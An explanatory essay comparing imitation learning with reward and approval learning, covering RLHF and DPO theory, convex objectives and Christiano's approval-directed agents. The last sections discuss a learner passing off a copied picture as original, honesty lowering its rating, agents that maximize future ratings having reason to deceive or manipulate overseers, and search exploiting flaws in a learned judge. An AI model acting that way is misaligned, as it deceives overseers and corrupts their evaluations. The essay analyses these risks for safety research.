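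The formula can explain this person's answers and comparisons if B doesn't always come to mind. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 2 and 0, and k is 1.79. If the person considers all three answers 36% of the time and only A and C the rest of the time, they give A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They also prefer B to A in 86% of comparisons. But an observer who sees only the answers doesn't know how often B came to mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that guessing the wrong set of options can lead to inferring the wrong reward.

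Even with the right options, the formula unifies the evidence but leaves two different targets. It treats a demonstration as evidence about a reward, and the robot then maximizes that reward by always answering B. A clone trained on the same demonstrations answers A 60% of the time.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea in ten environments to six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of judgment about groups of similar situations and actions. Since nobody can list every trajectory a demonstrator might have chosen, the researchers trained the reward model to prefer each demonstration to random behavior, much as D-REX trains its reward model to prefer runs with less noise.

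In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the expert's. Judgments about groups usually did best, but demonstrations did best on a simulated swimmer. All the feedback came from the true reward or from experts trained on it, so the experiments don't include anyone whose demonstrations and judgments disagree.

### Training as fitting a target distribution

The case for a single target can also start from the policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the best policy under a KL penalty, ref(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z, has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, and the exponential of the reward serves as the evidence.

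On this account, KL-regularized RL fits the policy to a target distribution, as SFT does, but the two use opposite directions of the KL divergence and get their targets from different places. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because it fits the target, not because it maximizes reward. As evidence, they note that RL without the KL term makes a language model collapse onto a few high-scoring texts. They also note that Generative Distributional Control, which fits a target through the forward KL and isn't equivalent to RL, gives results comparable to KL-regularized RL.

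These observations are good evidence that the KL term matters, but we still need the reward, because we can't construct the target without the rater's scores.

Whether collapse is a fault also depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues grant that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one. But they argue that a full distribution lets us measure a model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

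The theory also only loosely describes actual training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. A penalty can raise the reward model's score at a given KL divergence without raising the true reward. Korbak and colleagues note that their account doesn't yet explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

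### When a reward model makes no difference

Reward models learn by maximizing likelihood, so RLHF might be a roundabout form of likelihood training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is, under certain assumptions. The paper compares two ways of learning from raters' choices. Online training fits a reward model, then uses RL to train the language model on its own answers. Offline training, such as DPO, skips the reward model and uses the language model's log-probabilities as the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss.

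The two have the same optimal policy if:

- the reward models can represent exactly the scores that the policies' log-probabilities can represent;
- both kinds of training reach their optimum;
- RL maximizes reward plus entropy, with no reference policy.

Both kinds of training minimize the same loss over the same set of scoring functions, so the best reward model's scores equal the best policy's log-probabilities. Using RL to maximize those scores plus entropy then produces the same policy. The result extends to DPO and RL with a KL penalty if the policy class contains the best policy for each.

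With enough of the rater's comparisons, both routes lead to probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 for the three answers. Neither leads to the demonstrator's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because the training maximizes the likelihood of the rater's choices. The theorem therefore shows that two ways of learning from approval reach the same result, but not that learning from approval is a form of copying the demonstrator.

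Swamy and colleagues also prove that, with a linear loss, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) has the same average update as SFT, whatever the policy and reward classes are. SPIN trains a model to prefer a demonstrator's answers to its own, so in this case the comparison amounts to imitation. The demonstrator's answers contribute the SFT gradient, while the model's own answers contribute the average of ∇log π, which is zero because it is the policy gradient for a constant reward. With a finite sample, the model's own answers only add noise.

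### Why the detour through a judge still helps

Online training usually does better, which is surprising if both routes can reach the same policy. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgments.

Swamy and colleagues studied this on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Online and offline training started from the same SFT model and used the same human comparisons and the same DPO loss. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model to prefer the top one to the bottom one. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training, and the lead was about the same with only a fraction of the comparisons. Online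 training also improved models that had already been trained offline on the same data.

They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons |
| Offline training fails to stay near the reference | Both kinds of training used the same regularizer |
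| Online training is easier to optimize | Nearly tripling the number of online prompts hardly helped |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Online training still improved the offline model when all the data came from one SFT model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, which also needs explaining |

Swamy and colleagues don't claim to have ruled these factors out completely. They favor an explanation called the generation–verification gap, in which judging an answer is simpler to learn than producing it. In a maze, a judge only has to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right turn at every junction.

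A reward model as large as the policy could represent equally complicated functions, but neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple ones. Fitting the reward model therefore tends to produce a simple reward function. RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while offline training searches among all policies. The reward model helps by narrowing the search, although it adds no information.

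If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they asked for two-word summaries, online training gained about one point at most. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human reference summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference, which is enough to write it out. Online training did not improve scores here, although more offline training improved them slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

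Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging summaries is comparatively simple. However, Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend on exact wording, which offers another possible explanation. Two words leave little room for rewording, and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so that dependence would also explain why the gap disappeared in both tests.

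The test with Hamiltonian cycles also showed that a generation–verification gap doesn't always make an implicit reward less accurate. The gap could still explain why RL finds a better policy, since the implicit reward model in that test never produced a valid cycle. Tasks with a simple rule and only one acceptable wording would help separate the explanations.

### Why no fixed reward produces a mixture

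The strongest mathematical case for two targets concerns the shape of the objectives. If d(s, a) is the policy's occupancy measure, its expected reward is

J(π) = sum over s and a of d(s, a) · r(s, a).

Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure d, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible occupancy measures. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so a policy that mixes several actions can tie with the best deterministic policy but can't beat it. Imitation minimizes a divergence from the demonstrator, which is convex and reaches its minimum at the demonstrator's own mixture of actions.

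*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. Copying the three-answer demonstrator is one example, because any reward that makes the demonstrator's mixture of answers optimal makes every other policy optimal too.

As with sharpening, using the demonstrator's log-probabilities as a fixed reward leads the learner to always answer A. Adding an entropy bonus of equal weight makes copying optimal:

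| Policy | Average log-probability | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| One third each | −1.34 | 1.10 | −0.24 |
| Copy of the demonstrator | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The learner's entropy plus the average log-probability of its answers under the demonstrator equals minus the reverse KL divergence from the demonstrator, so the sum can't exceed zero. But the entropy bonus is not a fixed reward, because its value for an answer y is −log π(y), which shrinks as the learner gives that answer more often.

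Zahavy and colleagues turn this into a general method. They rewrite a convex objective as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other uses RL to maximize them. The first player can calculate the rewards from the slope of the objective at the average of all policies so far. The average policy approaches the optimum, though the latest one may not.

Suppose the objective is to minimize the squared distance between the learner's average probabilities and the demonstrator's. Each answer's reward is then proportional to the demonstrator's probability for it minus the learner's average so far. If the learner starts with A, the rewards are −0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so it answers B next. After ten rounds it has answered A six times, B three times and C once, although its policy in each round was deterministic. All the rewards are then zero, just as a discriminator's reward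 is the same for every answer once the learner matches the demonstrator. With the rater's scores as the reward, the learner would answer B in every round.

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and GAIL are cases of this game. So is ordinary RL, where the objective is linear and its slope is the same everywhere, so the reward never changes. In this sense imitation and approval belong to one family of objectives, and any RL algorithm can serve as the second player. Imitation is still a different target from maximizing a rater's fixed scores, because it needs a reward that changes as the learner's behavior changes.

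Imitation and approval can differ in whose behavior or judgment the objective comes from, as well as in its shape. If the demonstrator always answers A and the rater prefers B, a fixed reward for A is enough to copy the demonstrator, but it doesn't match the rater's preference. Conversely, a rater may want variety across many answers, which no fixed score per answer can express.

### A block tower and an original picture

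Christiano describes three ways to reward a learner when a more capable expert is available. The expert can judge the learner's behavior directly, the learner can imitate the expert, or the learner can infer a reward from the expert's behavior. Christiano uses two examples to explain where these approaches fail.

Suppose an expert stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. The learner is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it stacks quickly. It should stack slowly, and an expert who judged the result would presumably approve. But the expert never stacks slowly and does stack quickly and fail 1% of the time, so a learner trained to imitate the expert may choose to stack quickly and fail.

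We can check this with the divergence that GAIL minimizes. Suppose the learner can either stack quickly and always fail, or stack slowly and always succeed. If we treat each combination of speed and result as one outcome, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert is 0.67 for stacking quickly and 0.69, the largest possible value, for stacking slowly. The imitator therefore gets slightly closer to the expert by stacking quickly, even though it fails every time.

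A discriminator given only the finished tower would favor slow stacking. That solves the problem, but someone has to decide that speed matters less than a standing tower. The expert could also stack slowly for the learner to copy, but would need to understand the learner's limits. Inferring a reward doesn't avoid the difficulty either. If the expert always builds perfect towers quickly, the demonstrations don't show how much quality the learner should give up for speed, or whether a tall tower is better than a stable one.

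In the other example, the learner has to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. Copying requires looking at one picture, while checking for originality may require comparing the result with every existing picture. This reverses the usual generation–verification gap, since producing a convincing answer is easier than judging it. A human judge may therefore approve the copy, and a discriminator may fail to distinguish it from original work. A reward function inferred from the expert's pictures would also have to detect copying.

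When a judge rates pictures directly, the learner can help it detect copying by showing which pictures it looked at. Adversarial imitation can't use this method, because the information would reveal to the discriminator whether a picture came from the learner or the expert. The judge may still miss copying if the learner memorized the original in its network weights. Training the learner to point out similarities also creates a conflict, because an honest explanation can lower its rating.

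### Whether an approval-directed agent is an imitator

Christiano uses the term "approval-directed agent" for an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers disagree about whether this is imitation. One view is that the agent imitates an unusual person who deliberates at length before every action. The opposing view is that this isn't imitation, because the agent can take creative actions that the overseer would approve of but never think of.

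The three answers help reconcile these views. Suppose a person thinks of ten answers, each drawn with the demonstrator's probabilities, and gives the one that the rater scores highest, which is B 97% of the time. An agent that imitates this person behaves the same way as one that samples ten of the demonstrator's answers and picks the one with the highest approval, so choosing by approval from a short list is equivalent to imitating someone who thinks longer.

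The equivalence fails when the agent searches far beyond what any person would consider. The demonstrator gives the fourth answer, D, one time in a billion, and the rater mistakenly scores it 10. The person who thinks of ten answers gives D about one time in a hundred million, while an agent that searches all possible answers always gives it.

The main safety argument for imitation is that people mostly consider actions they can judge reliably, so an imitator mostly stays within that range, while an agent that maximizes estimated approval can move outside it. An imitator would still copy the unsafe things people do, and its predictions of their actions can be wrong, but it doesn't search for the cases in which the prediction errs most in its favor.

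Approval can also serve as a standard for choosing between methods. *Learn policies or goals?* notes that designers of IRL algorithms already need a standard for comparing designs. An approval-directed agent applies such a standard explicitly, and could use goal inference whenever that leads to highly approved actions. In this sense approval is the more general target, since an overseer can approve of imitation in one situation and of something else in another.

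An agent that maximizes future ratings has a reason to deceive or manipulate its overseer, but one that rates its plans by the overseer's present judgment doesn't, because the overseer would disapprove of a plan to manipulate them. Human pride may work similarly. Someone who admires an honest friend may want the friend's approval but refuse to win it by pretending to be honest, because of what they imagine the friend would think of the pretense.

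An overseer can't rate every plan that a fast agent considers, so the agent needs a learned copy of the overseer's judgment. Like a reward model, this copy imitates evaluations rather than actions. It may differ from the overseer in ways that the agent's search exploits. Even an accurate copy can't usefully rate a plan for an advanced technology that the overseer doesn't understand, so it can limit the agent much as a demonstrator's skill limits an agent trained to imitate them.
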